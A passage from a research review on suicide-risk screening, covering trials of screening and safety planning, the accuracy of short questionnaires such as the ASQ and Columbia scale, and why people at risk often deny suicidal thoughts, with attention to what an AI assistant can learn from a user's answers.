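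| Study | What changed | Suicidal behaviour before or without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEYLE, screening arm | Clinical interview for pupils whose questionnaires showed risk | No significant difference in attempts after a year | |
| ED-SAFE, second phase | Universal screening | 22.9% attempted within a year | 21.5% |
| ED-SAFE, third phase | Screening, safety plan and phone calls | 22.9% attempted within a year | 18.3% |
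| ED-SAFE 2 | Better procedures and safety planning | 21.0% died by suicide or had a suicide-related acute visit within six months | 15.3% |
| Richards and colleagues | Depression screening, risk assessment, safety planning and care for substance use | 6.0 attempts per 10,000 patients within 90 days | 4.5 |

The SEYLE researchers assigned schools to one of four programmes. The first invited pupils whose questionnaires showed some risk to an interview with a psychologist or psychiatrist. The second trained school staff as gatekeepers with QPR, the third taught pupils about mental health in class, and the fourth, the control, put up posters. The main results appeared in The Lancet in 2015. After a year, 0.70% of pupils in the classroom programme reported a first suicide attempt during the study, compared with 1.51% in the control schools. Neither the screening programme nor the QPR training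 differed significantly from the control.

The trial tested an invitation to an interview rather than the effect of asking about suicide, because pupils in all four groups filled in the same long questionnaire, which included questions about suicide. Pupils who reported being suicidal at the time, who had the most to gain from screening, also received immediate help outside the normal procedure. The result therefore doesn't show that asking pupils about suicide is useless. The QPR result is perhaps more discouraging for anyone who hopes that chatbots could act as gatekeepers, although teachers who are trained to ask may not ask.

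ED-SAFE is the study people most often cite to show that screening alone does nothing. The eight departments first treated patients as usual, then screened everyone for suicide risk, and finally added an intervention consisting of a further assessment by the physician, a written safety plan and up to seven phone calls over the next year. In each phase the researchers followed several hundred adults who had recently attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts, 1,376 in all. Screening made almost no difference to the share who attempted suicide (relative risk 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.20). In the third phase, patients made about 30% fewer attempts in total than under usual care. That result is of borderline statistical significance (P = .05), and because the phases ran one after another, something else may have changed between them.

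ED-SAFE's weakness as a test of screening is that it recruited patients whose suicidal thoughts or behaviour were already in the medical record, even during the first phase, when the departments did not screen everyone. Universal screening is supposed to help the people whom staff would otherwise have missed, but the study could not recruit those people during usual care because nobody knew about them. The comparison therefore shows that patients already known to be suicidal fare no better in a hospital that also screens everyone else. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a larger study of the whole population might find advantages that theirs could not.

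Interviewers also called participants in all three phases and connected anyone at risk to a hotline, so even the usual-care patients got more follow-up than ordinary patients would. That may have reduced attempts in every phase and hidden part of the intervention's effect.

ED-SAFE 2 provides even less evidence about the effect of asking, because all 2,761 cases had already screened positive. It tested improvements in the care that followed. Staff reviewed their own procedures with coaching from engineers and learned to write safety plans with patients. Outcomes did not improve during the year in which departments introduced the changes, when 22% had a suicide-related visit or died by suicide, but the figure fell to 15.3% the following year. *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes "lifesaving benefits", but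 the data don't support that claim. Nine people died by suicide across all three phases, and nearly all the other outcomes were hospital visits, which can become rarer because people are safer or because they have stopped coming.

### Primary care and the arithmetic of safety plans

The study by Richards and colleagues is the best evidence so far that a programme that starts with screening can reduce suicide attempts. Nineteen practices in Washington State adopted a new routine on randomly assigned dates. Patients first answered two questions about depression. Those who scored high enough answered seven more, including the item on suicidal thoughts, and patients with frequent thoughts then answered a written version of the Columbia questions. If someone reported a plan or some intent, a social worker was supposed to write a safety plan with them that day. Suicide attempts within 90 days of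 a visit fell by 1.5 per 10,000 patients (confidence interval 0.4 to 2.6).

Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Suicide attempts decreased after adding suicide care to primary care* (2024) calls this the first study to show that primary care screening, followed by safety planning, improved suicide prevention. But safety planning hardly increased, rising from 32.8 to 38.3 per 10,000 patients. That is 5.5 more plans per 10,000 patients, alongside 1.5 fewer attempts. If the extra plans were responsible, about four plans were enough to prevent one attempt within three months. The much more demanding ED-SAFE programme had to treat about 22 people to keep one from attempting suicide over a year.

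So most of the fall probably came from something else. The practices began screening for alcohol and drug problems and providing systematic care for depression at the same time, and either could reduce attempts among people without a safety plan. Chance may also have inflated the estimate. At the cautious end of the confidence interval, it would take about 14 extra plans to prevent one attempt, which is more plausible. The study supports the whole package but can't show how much the suicide questions contributed.

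The study by Richards and colleagues weakens the argument that nobody could run a large enough trial. To have a good chance of detecting a 25% fall from 6 suicide attempts per 10,000 patients, researchers would need about 370,000 people in each group, and more if they randomized whole clinics. That is far more than an ordinary trial enrolls, but the study included records on 255,789 patients from the usual-care period alone.

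### Where people drop out

In the SEYLE study, few pupils whose answers showed some risk went on to receive treatment. Lustig, Kaess and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of school-based screening on service use in adolescents at risk*, followed these pupils, excluding those who needed immediate help. For every 1,000 in the screening arm, 407 came to the interview and interviewers referred 113 for treatment. A year later, 41 had received professional care, compared with 31 per 1,000 in the control schools, where pupils were not invited to an interview.

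Screening with questionnaires and psychologists thus brought at most ten more pupils into care for every thousand it flagged, a difference that chance could explain. If the difference were real and care prevented an attempt by one in 22 of those additional pupils, as it did in ED-SAFE's much higher-risk patients, screening would prevent about one attempt for every 2,200 pupils flagged. SEYLE was very unlikely to detect a benefit that small, because its analysis included only 1,314 pupils. A larger benefit was also very unlikely, because so many pupils dropped out between screening and care.

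Asking can first fail at disclosure, because some people who have suicidal thoughts say they don't. In interviews that O'Connor's team cites, people who had screened positive for depression thought it appropriate for a clinician to ask about suicide in that context. They hoped disclosure would bring help, but they also feared shame or losing control over what happened next. It mattered to them whether the clinician would listen without judging.

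How many people are lost at the next step depends on how easy the help is to reach. More SEYLE pupils came to the interview when the wait was short and when it took place at their own school. Only about 10% of those the interviewers referred elsewhere had received appropriate care a year later. Many clinicians therefore favour a warm handoff, in which the person who asked introduces the patient to whoever will help next, instead of giving them a number to ring. The primary care practices in Washington did this when they sent patients to a social worker in the building. Trials in emergency departments suggest that extra effort at this point gets more young people into treatment. In one trial, minority youths who received a brief family session were more likely to start treatment after discharge than those who received usual care, but no more likely to get an adequate amount of it.

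The evidence is stronger for the support people get once they are in contact with a helper. Psychiatric News (2018) reported on a study of veterans by Stanley and colleagues, which compared emergency departments that offered a safety plan and follow-up calls to departments that did not. Over six months, 3.0% of the patients who got the plan and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of the others. Psychiatric News' *Safety Planning for Suicidal Patients in ED Linked to Lower Readmissions* (2024) describes a similar pattern over 30 days among patients with suicidal behaviour. Neither study randomized patients, and hospitals that make safety planning routine may also be better in other ways. Still, the results are consistent with ED-SAFE 2, and a safety plan costs little to provide.

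Follow-up contact may be as important as the safety plan. In ED-SAFE's third phase, only 37% of the patients who completed a first call said they had received a written safety plan in the hospital, and physicians almost never documented the special assessment the researchers had designed. About 61% of patients completed at least one call, usually several, and those who did not pick up got voicemails and letters. If the third phase did reduce attempts, the calls and letters are the most likely reason. *Active contact and follow-up interventions to prevent repeat suicide attempts* cites an earlier review in which brief contact by phone, letter or postcard reduced repeat suicidal behaviour over 12 months, although Miller's team describes the results for letters and postcards as mixed.

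In one study, researchers arranged for suicidal adolescents leaving psychiatric hospital to have support from adults they had chosen. Eleven to fourteen years later, 2 of the 223 who had this support had died of any cause, compared with 13 of the 225 who had received usual treatment. The programme had shown no effect on suicidal thoughts, its main target, and Viswanathan and colleagues could not rule out chance, so the study would be worth repeating.

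*Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* calls the ED-SAFE intervention resource-intensive and hard to sustain without research support. An AI assistant could follow up with millions of people at almost no cost, but the callers in ED-SAFE were mostly psychologists with weekly supervision. They knew the patient's history and could also talk to a relative. It is unknown whether a message from software would have a similar effect.

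### Getting people to use a helpline

Most assistants have no clinical staff on site, so they can usually only refer people to a crisis line. Many people ignore the number. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested a way to get more people to use crisis services. They ran the study on Koko, an online peer-support service, where a classifier identified posts that suggested a crisis. Only about 22% of the people it identified said they were very likely to use the crisis services offered. The most common reasons for not using them were that people just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

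Half of the participants got a short automated exchange that asked what was putting them off using a crisis service and replied to that reason. Several hours later, people in this group were 23% more likely to have used a crisis service than people who had received only the referrals. An assistant could easily do the same. If the sleepless user says yes and then adds that a helpline would only send the police, the assistant can respond to that fear, whereas a banner would just repeat the helpline's number.

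The result needs some caution because only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and those who had called a helpline may have been more likely to reply. The trial also measured contact with a service over only a few hours, and did not test whether the people who made contact were less likely to attempt suicide. Even so, this trial comes closest to an assistant's position. The software had no clinician or medical record to draw on, and it improved contact with services, one of the steps at which school and hospital programmes lose people.

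## How accurately short questionnaires find people at risk

Most clinics try to identify suicidal people with a handful of questions. Research has found that these short questionnaires are fairly good at finding people who are having suicidal thoughts now, but bad at predicting who will later attempt suicide or die by it.

### What the main questionnaires ask

The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) are four yes-or-no questions that take under two minutes. According to NIMH's *ASQ Information Sheet*, staff ask whether the patient has recently wished to be dead, has felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead, has had thoughts of killing themselves in the past week, or has ever tried to. A yes to any question, or a refusal to answer, makes the result positive. Staff then ask a fifth question about whether the patient is having thoughts of killing themselves right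 now. A patient who says yes needs a full mental health evaluation at once, and staff keep them in sight until it happens. A patient who says no gets a brief safety assessment to determine whether they need the full evaluation. Neither patient may leave before someone has evaluated their safety.

The screening version of the Columbia scale condenses the longer interview into six questions. The first five ask, in order, about a wish to be dead, thoughts of killing oneself, thoughts about how, an intention to act, and a worked-out plan. The sixth asks whether the person has done, started or prepared anything to end their life. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, tested these questions at a psychiatric emergency department in Stockholm. Under the scale's general guidelines, someone who says yes only to the first or second question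 is at low risk, a yes to the third means moderate risk, and a yes to any of the last three means high risk. A person who has thought of killing themselves but not about how therefore counts as "low risk", which is easy to misread as "no suicidal thoughts".

Item 9 of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire asks how often, over the past two weeks, the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The four answers run from "not at all" to "nearly every day". Clinics differ on which answers call for action, and the practices in Washington State followed up only when the thoughts were frequent. A positive answer is hard to interpret because the item combines a passive wish to be dead with self-injury, which may involve no wish to die.

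An adaptive questionnaire chooses each question based on earlier answers, so it can cover more topics without taking much longer. The Computerized Adaptive Screen for Suicidal Youth (CASSY) has 72 questions about factors that raise or lower risk. Each adolescent answers about 11 of them, always including three from the ASQ. The CASSY then estimates the probability that the adolescent will attempt suicide in the next three months, and each clinic decides how high the probability must be before staff act. The CASSY requires a licence and a computer, whereas the ASQ is free.

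The choice of questionnaire can greatly change how many people test positive. In *Elevated rate of suicide risk in individuals with opioid use disorder*, 12.4% of participants were positive on item 9 and 30.6% on the ASQ on the same day, probably partly because the ASQ counts a suicide attempt at any time in the past. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Implementation of Universal Suicide Risk Screening for Youth* covers 13,566 visits by young people for surgery and other procedures. The ASQ was positive in 494 visits (3.6%), but in 300 of those the only yes was to the question about a past attempt. Patients said yes to the question about current suicidal thoughts in seven visits. The 3.6% positive rate therefore greatly overstates how many people in this group were suicidal.

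### Finding people who have suicidal thoughts now

The table gives results for three of the questionnaires. The ASQ figures for present thoughts come from the study that created the ASQ, *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)* (2012), and from Horowitz, Snyder and colleagues' *Validation of the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions for Adult Medical Inpatients* (2020). The figures for attempts come from Brent, Horowitz and colleagues' *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* (2023), and those for deaths come from Bjureberg's team. The PPVs marked "about" were calculated from the published counts and percentages.

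| Questionnaire | Who answered | Target condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ | 524 emergency patients aged 10 to 21 | Suicidal thoughts now | 97% | 88% | about 64% |
| ASQ | 727 adults in hospital | Suicidal thoughts now | 100% | 89% | about 32% |
| ASQ | 2,740 adolescent emergency patients | Attempt within three months | 95% | 59% | 13% |
| CASSY | The same adolescents | Attempt within three months | 94% | 64% | 14% |
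| Columbia, third question or beyond | 18,684 psychiatric emergency patients | Suicide within a week | 57% | 76% | about 0.2% |
| Columbia, third question or beyond | The same patients | Suicide within a year | 41% | 76% | about 1% |

The figures for current suicidal thoughts are good but less certain than they look. The researchers who created the ASQ asked patients 17 candidate questions, kept the four that worked best together, and reported how well those four did with the same patients. A questionnaire fitted to one group usually does somewhat worse with another. The adult study is reassuring because it tested the same four questions on new people, but only 35 of them had significant suicidal thoughts, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 90%.

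Both studies checked the short questionnaire against a longer one about suicidal thoughts, not against a clinical interview. The adult version of the longer questionnaire has 25 questions. The 97% and 100% therefore measure how often the two questionnaires agree when the same person fills in both, and can't show how many people hid their thoughts on both.

Some researchers have compared short questionnaires with a clinician's judgment instead. In one group of roughly 1,400 patients, item 9 flagged about 350 people, the Columbia questions flagged 85, and clinicians judged 20 to be at risk. The Columbia questions flagged 19 of those 20, with a specificity of 95%. But the clinicians may have been judging danger rather than whether patients had suicidal thoughts, so some of the other 66 people the Columbia questions flagged may well have answered truthfully.

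The share of positive results that are correct also depends on who answers. The ASQ's published figures imply that 13 of 32 positive results were correct among young people who came to the emergency department for a medical or surgical problem, compared with 82 of 116 among those who came for a psychiatric problem. This favours cued asking over universal screening, because a positive answer is more often right when there was already some reason to ask. But distress raises the number of false alarms as well as real cases. Among patients without significant suicidal thoughts, about a third of the psychiatric patients tested positive, compared with about 6% of the medical and surgical patients.

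There is much less evidence outside hospitals. For the US Preventive Services Task Force, O'Connor and colleagues found only three studies of accuracy in adult primary care, each of a different instrument. One included three people with suicidal thoughts or at very high risk, and another included 12. By contrast, the team had 47 studies of the PHQ-9 as a test for depression. The single study of young people in *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* tested a 20-question form on 581 students at risk of dropping out of high school. The form had a sensitivity of about 90%, but it flagged 40% of the students who were not at raised risk of suicide.

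A few direct questions probably identify most people who are having suicidal thoughts and are willing to say so, but relying on the exact percentages would be a mistake.

### Predicting attempts with the same questions

The ASQ has also been tested on how well it predicts later suicide attempts, rather than how well it detects suicidal thoughts. Brent's team gave it to adolescents at 15 emergency departments and interviewed them or their parents three months later. Of the 2,740 they reached, 163 had attempted suicide, and 155 of those had tested positive, a sensitivity of 95%. But 1,217 adolescents had tested positive in all, so only about one positive result in eight preceded an attempt.

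The rarity of attempts, which is the usual explanation, is only part of the reason. The odds after a positive result are the odds before the test multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio. That ratio is the sensitivity divided by the share of people without the condition who test positive.

- For present thoughts, the ASQ's likelihood ratio is 0.969 / 0.124, or about 7.8.
- For an attempt within three months, it is 0.951 / 0.412, or about 2.3.

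In Brent's study, the odds of an attempt before the test were 163 to 2,577, or about 0.063. Multiplying by 2.3 gives 0.146, which is a probability of 13%. If the ASQ had separated future attempts from non-attempts as sharply as it separates people with and without present thoughts, the same calculation would have given 33%. Rarity therefore explains some of the gap between the PPVs of 64% and 13%, and weaker discrimination explains the rest. (The two studies had different mixes of patients, so the split is rough.)

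Questionnaires are weaker at distinguishing people who will attempt suicide from those who won't, because most people with suicidal thoughts do not act on them. In Brent's study, 837 adolescents said they had thought about killing themselves in the past week, and 704 of them made no attempt in the next three months. Those 704 count as false positives for a suicide attempt, although they may all have reported their thoughts truthfully and many of them surely needed help.

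Suicide attempts were particularly hard to predict among adolescents who came in with a psychiatric problem. Of these 1,105 patients, 84% tested positive on the ASQ, and its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.57. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later attempted suicide had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. The CASSY did better in this group, with an AUC of 0.72, so its extra questions do help. Even so, 75% of the psychiatric patients who made no attempt scored above its best threshold.

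That threshold also made the CASSY look a little more accurate than it is, because the researchers picked it using the same adolescents they tested it on. A threshold chosen in an earlier sample for a specificity of 80% had a specificity of 72.5% in this one. The study also lost 30% of the adolescents before the follow-up, and those with psychiatric problems were among the most likely to drop out.

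### Larger studies that follow people through records

Some studies link the answers to later hospital records or death registers instead of doing follow-up interviews. This allows much larger samples, but the records miss attempts that never lead to medical care. *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk* linked ASQ results from a children's emergency department to later visits and state death records. Brent and colleagues put the ASQ's sensitivity in that study of 15,003 young people at 77% and its specificity at 85%.

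According to *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors*, which summarises research on the ASQ, young people with a positive result returned with a suicide-related problem, or died by suicide, at 6.8 times the rate of those with a negative result when the department screened everyone, and at 4.8 times the rate when staff screened selectively. These figures are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an outcome occurs in two groups. The differences are large, but a hazard ratio doesn't measure how likely the outcome is for an individual patient.

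Item 9 of the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Psychiatric News (2013) described a study of outpatients in Seattle in which 4% of those who reported such thoughts "nearly every day" attempted suicide within a year, compared with 0.4% of those who answered "not at all". The risk was ten times as high, yet 96% of the people in the highest category made no recorded attempt in that time. *PHQ-9 and Suicide Prevention*, a summary from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center, adds that the 13% of the sample with frequent thoughts accounted for 53% of the attempts and 54% of the suicides. The item therefore helps identify people at higher risk, but nearly half of those who died had reported only occasional thoughts or none.

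Item 9 may also add little information beyond the other questions. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, a study of a version for teenagers, young people who endorsed item 9 later attempted suicide at 9.8 times the rate of those who did not. After the researchers accounted for the other answers, the ratio fell to 1.27, which chance could explain. The strongest remaining predictor was item 13, which asks about past attempts, with a ratio of 3.1.

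Deaths are even harder to predict. Bjureberg's team followed 18,684 patients through the Swedish death register, and 13 of them died by suicide within a week. Seven of the 13 had said yes to the third Columbia question or a later one. In all, 3,776 patients had met that threshold, so about one in 540 of them died by suicide that week. Over a year, 107 patients died by suicide, and 63 of them had scored below the threshold.

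Even a much more accurate questionnaire would have a low positive predictive value (PPV). Bjureberg and colleagues calculate that a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, far better than any now available, would have a PPV of 1.3% for suicide within a week among patients at a psychiatric emergency department. The PPV would be even lower in the general population, where suicide is far less common.

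### Fifty years of attempts to predict suicide

The best-known review of the field, published by Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues in 2017, gathered 365 studies from the previous fifty years. They covered risk factors such as depression, hopelessness, earlier self-harm and suicidal thoughts. No category of risk factor predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths much better than chance, and prediction had not improved over the fifty years. Most of the studies had tested one factor at a time, usually over long periods, so the review did not rule out that many factors together could predict better over shorter periods.

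Scales that combine several factors have not done much better. In the same year, Carter and colleagues pooled studies of risk scales, many of them used with patients treated in hospital for self-harm. Of the people the scales rated high-risk, about 5.5% died by suicide and 26% harmed themselves again.

Researchers hoped machine learning would do better, because an algorithm can weigh hundreds of facts from a medical record at once. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a whole group of patients forward, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% for suicide. Their PPV was 6%, almost the same as that of the older scales. For hospital-treated self-harm, the sensitivity was 46% and the PPV was 17%.

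Many individual studies report much better results, often because of how they choose their subjects. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who harmed themselves with people who did not. Sometimes the two groups are equal in size, so half the sample has the outcome and PPV looks excellent. The groups also often differ more sharply than the patients a clinician would have to tell apart. Pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in the case-control studies and 46% in the others. Spittal's team judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

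A more favourable review from the same year, *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, reports an AUC of 0.84 for attempts. This is compatible with Spittal's findings because AUC does not depend on how common the outcome is, so an algorithm can have a high AUC even when most of its alarms are false. For self-injury, the adolescent review reports a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 96%, a pattern very similar to Spittal's.

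Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets intensive care. That seems right for the algorithms they studied, but it does not settle whether a classifier can recognise suicidal thoughts in a conversation, because they excluded studies whose only outcome was suicidal ideation. Forecasting a hospital visit months ahead from old medical records is much harder than recognising suicidal thoughts in what someone wrote a minute ago.

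### Why the English guideline rejects risk tools

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm (NG225), England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who should get treatment or be discharged. It also tells them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for those purposes. NICE recommends that clinicians instead assess each person's needs and work out how to keep them safe.

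The accuracy figures explain most of this. If a hospital reserves care for patients with high scores, it turns away many of the people who will die. In Stockholm, six of the 13 people who died within a week did not have high scores. The hospital would also give its most intensive care to a great many people who would not have died, and for some of them that might mean an unwanted hospital stay. Spittal's team likewise recommends that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm get a needs assessment, treatment for the problems that can be changed, and effective aftercare.

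Defenders of screening reasonably answer that they are not trying to predict deaths. Bjureberg and colleagues accept that the Columbia questions should guide only decisions where false positives are tolerable, such as whom to assess more fully or whom to offer a safety plan or a phone call. Brent and colleagues point out that most young people who test positive have had at least one psychiatric disorder, so a referral is often appropriate even if they would never have attempted suicide. On this view, the relevant PPV is the share of positives who need help, which is probably much higher than 13%.

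Treatment can make a screen look less accurate than it is. In Stockholm, doctors admitted about half of the patients who scored above the threshold. If admission or later care saved any of them, those patients appear in the statistics as false positives. It's impossible to tell from the data how often this happened. Patients admitted after a high score were, if anything, more likely to die within a year than those who went home, presumably because doctors admitted the people they were most worried about.

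Fazel and Wolf defended risk tools differently in 2017, arguing that they do not perform worse than clinical judgment. That matters because a clinician who stops using a scale still has to decide what to do. But under NG225, care should not depend on a forecast, whether it comes from a scale or a clinician's intuition.

The two sides are closer than they sound. NG225 covers people who have already harmed themselves and contains no advice against asking about suicidal thoughts, and most defenders of screening do not want a score to decide who gets care. They mainly disagree about what should follow from the answers. Under the ASQ procedure, a patient who says no to all four questions needs no intervention unless a clinician thinks otherwise, and a patient who says yes to any of them may not leave until someone has evaluated them. The first rule relies heavily on negative answers, and the second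 places a real burden on someone whose only yes was about an attempt years ago. A brief assessment is a reasonable response to such an answer, but keeping the person in the building is harder to justify.

### What an answer can tell an assistant

If the assistant asks the sleepless user, "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?", the closest match in this research is the ASQ's third question, about thoughts of killing oneself in the past week. That question alone predicted attempts about as well as all four ASQ questions together. Of the adolescents who said yes, 16% attempted suicide within three months, compared with 1.6% of those who said no. The Seattle researchers found the same tenfold difference with item 9, but these adolescents were at much higher risk because so many of them had come for psychiatric help. Brent and colleagues still advise against relying on a single question,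 partly because suicidal thoughts seem to predict attempts less well among Black adolescents.

A user who answers yes is therefore very probably having suicidal thoughts, which is reason enough for the assistant to keep talking and help them reach someone. The answer is weak evidence of whether they will act on those thoughts. An assistant that used it to rank users by risk, and gave better help to those at the top, would repeat the mistake that NG225 warns against.

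A "no" answer is less reliable. Of the 163 adolescents who attempted suicide in Brent's study, 30 had said they had no thoughts of killing themselves in the past week. Some may have hidden these thoughts, and others may have developed them later. In Stockholm, the Columbia questions distinguished people who died by suicide from the others better over a week (AUC 0.72) than over a year (0.62). This is a reason for an assistant that talks to the same person for months not to treat an old answer as current.

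The user's own words are also evidence that something might be wrong. "Everyone would be better off without me" is close to the ASQ's second question, and a hospital patient who answered yes to that question would already have screened positive. The assistant would still need to find out whether the remark was about the office or about wanting to die. A plain question about ending one's life does that better than item 9, which asks about several things at once.

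The ASQ's 97% can't be assumed to hold for an AI assistant, because researchers measured it by asking hospital patients four fixed questions and checking the answers against a longer form. An assistant would probably ask one question, worded to fit the conversation, of someone who had come for help with something else, such as an email. Even in clinics, the published accuracy applies only when staff ask the questions. In the health system described in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, records showed a completed ASQ for only 62.7% of the 42,915 occasions in the study. Software could ask more reliably, but developers would have to test its wording with its users to learn how accurate it is.

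## Why people at risk answer no

Suppose the sleepless user answers, "No, I was just venting." That answer is only somewhat reassuring, because many people who died by suicide had told a clinician that they were not thinking of it.

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that covered 5,811 suicides. On average, about 60% of the people who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment. Outside psychiatric care, the figure was nearly 80%. These figures are a looser measure than the share of people who denied suicidal thoughts when asked. The cohort studies followed people for nine years on average, so the thoughts may have begun long after the assessment. Only 19 of the 71 studies used a structured method of asking, so some people may never have been asked.

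Clinicians often don't ask patients about suicidal thoughts. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, a Swedish study of specialist care for physical illness, found notes of suicidal thoughts or behaviour for only 24% of people in the two years before their suicide. Most of those who saw a doctor in their last month had no assessment of suicide risk. *Suicide risk assessment and content of VA health care contacts* examined the records of Oregon veterans who died by suicide. Clinicians had asked about suicidal thoughts at 18 of 112 last appointments, and 13 of those 18 veterans said they had none.

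A review of 22 studies by the psychologist Joseph Obegi, described in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021), gives a better estimate of outright denial. Roughly half of the people who died by suicide and about 30% of those who attempted it had denied suicidal thoughts in the week or month before.

These are shares of the people who died or made an attempt. The risk for someone who says no is far lower, because nearly everyone who says no will not die by suicide. McHugh's team put the sensitivity of expressed ideation for later suicide at 41% and the specificity at 86%, so the absence of expressed thoughts multiplies the odds of suicide by 0.59 / 0.86, or about 0.69. A "no" therefore only slightly changes the estimated risk of suicide. It is better evidence about whether someone is having suicidal thoughts now, but how much better depends on why people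 say no.

### Thoughts that come and go

People at risk may say no because they are hiding the thoughts, aren't having them at that moment, or don't think the question describes what they are going through. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* reports all three explanations from interviews with 26 patients in Washington State who had attempted suicide within 60 days of answering "not at all" to item 9 of the PHQ-9.

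Many of the patients said their answer had been true when they gave it. "It didn't take very long to change that," one said. Ten had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several described unplanned attempts. The interviews can't show how common each reason is, because the sample was small and some people may find it easier to tell a researcher that the thoughts came later than to admit having hidden them.

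Studies in which people answer questions several times a day make the patients' explanation believable. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* describes a study in which 54 people who had recently attempted suicide rated their suicidal thoughts four times a day for 28 days. About a third of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least a standard deviation. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* (Millner, Lee and Nock, 2015) reports an online survey of adults. Among those who had attempted suicide, the median time between decision and attempt was 30 minutes, so scheduled questions are unlikely to fall within that period.

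Suicidal thoughts differ between people as well as over time. *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?* cites research in which changes within the same person accounted for 25% of the variance in passive ideation and 36% of the variance in active ideation. The rest came from differences between people, some of whom had more of these thoughts throughout. An honest "no" today is therefore some evidence about whether a person will have suicidal thoughts tomorrow, but poor evidence about next month.

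### When the question does not fit

One of the patients in Washington never felt suicidal for days in advance, so he had nothing to report. He said he would have answered "absolutely" if someone had asked whether he was emotionally overwhelmed. Another patient had lived with passing thoughts of suicide for most of his life and did not always mention them.

Millner's survey shows how often a single question can miss people who have had suicidal thoughts. In the survey, 332 people answered no to "Have you ever seriously thought about killing yourself?" When given a list of more specific thoughts, 14% of them reported having at some time thought "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should kill myself". Another 38% reported only passive thoughts, such as wishing they were dead or could disappear. Many of these people had answered the first question correctly, since a passing or passive thought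 is not a serious thought of killing oneself. But a clinician who took "no" to mean "no suicidal ideation of any kind" would have been wrong in about half of the 332 cases.

Questions about past attempts also misclassified people. Of those who said they had never attempted suicide, 6.4% had done something that met the standard definition of an attempt, while 10.7% of those who reported an attempt had not. When the researchers defined an attempt in the question and added other answer options, such as an attempt the person had broken off, these errors fell to 4.2% and 4.8%. The team had advertised partly for people with suicidal thoughts, so the exact rates won't apply to an assistant's users.

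The wording of a question can also push people towards an answer. McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, studied recordings of 319 psychiatric appointments in the UK and found 83 questions about suicidal thoughts, all of which invited a yes or a no. "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" leans towards no, while "Do you become suicidal?" leans towards yes. The word "any" also favours a no, and "some" favours a yes.

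| Answer the question leaned towards | Questions | Patients said no | Patients said yes | Patients gave a longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 62 | 66% | 10% | 24% |
| Yes | 21 | 43% | 38% | 19% |

The psychiatrists chose their own wording, and may have worded the question to invite a no when they already thought a patient was safe. McCabe and colleagues found no significant link between the wording and patients' symptom ratings, but they had ratings for only 66 patients and could have missed one. They cite stronger evidence from a randomized trial on medical concerns in general. Doctors who asked whether patients had "some" other concerns to discuss were better at bringing them out than doctors who asked about "any".

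McCabe and colleagues also conclude that questions leaning towards yes do not bias people towards saying yes. Their data don't establish this, because "yes" was four times as common after those questions and nobody checked which answers were true. Still, a mistaken "yes" leads to more questions, which can correct it, whereas the psychiatrists moved on to the next topic when patients said no.

About a quarter of the patients answered neither yes nor no. One woman, in tears, said she would sometimes like it all to stop. The psychiatrist kept rephrasing the question, eventually got a "no" when asking whether she had ever harmed herself, and moved on to other symptoms. A user may well type something similar to an assistant, such as "I don't know, I just want it to stop", which is much closer to a yes than to a no.

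### What people fear will happen

In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), 66 psychotherapy clients explained why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all a forced hospital stay, which they expected even for mild thoughts. Shame was the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

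Hom, Stanley and colleagues, in *Are you having thoughts of suicide?*, found a different ranking among 306 students who had had suicidal thoughts at some point. Stigma was the most common barrier to a true answer. The difference may be due to who was asking. A therapist can start the process of hospital admission, whereas the students were describing questions from all sorts of people, including some who could do little more than judge them.

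Among the young people in *Non-disclosing youth*, 26% gave doubts about confidentiality as a reason for not telling a mental health professional about their suicidal thoughts, and about 16% believed the thoughts would go away or were just a phase. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counsellor because she was studying outside her home state and did not know the reporting laws. In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a study of TikTok videos, posts mention hospital most often, but some are about parents finding out. Fear of the police can be well founded, because crisis lines sometimes send them. Saltz and Leibowicz note that this is especially fraught for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence.

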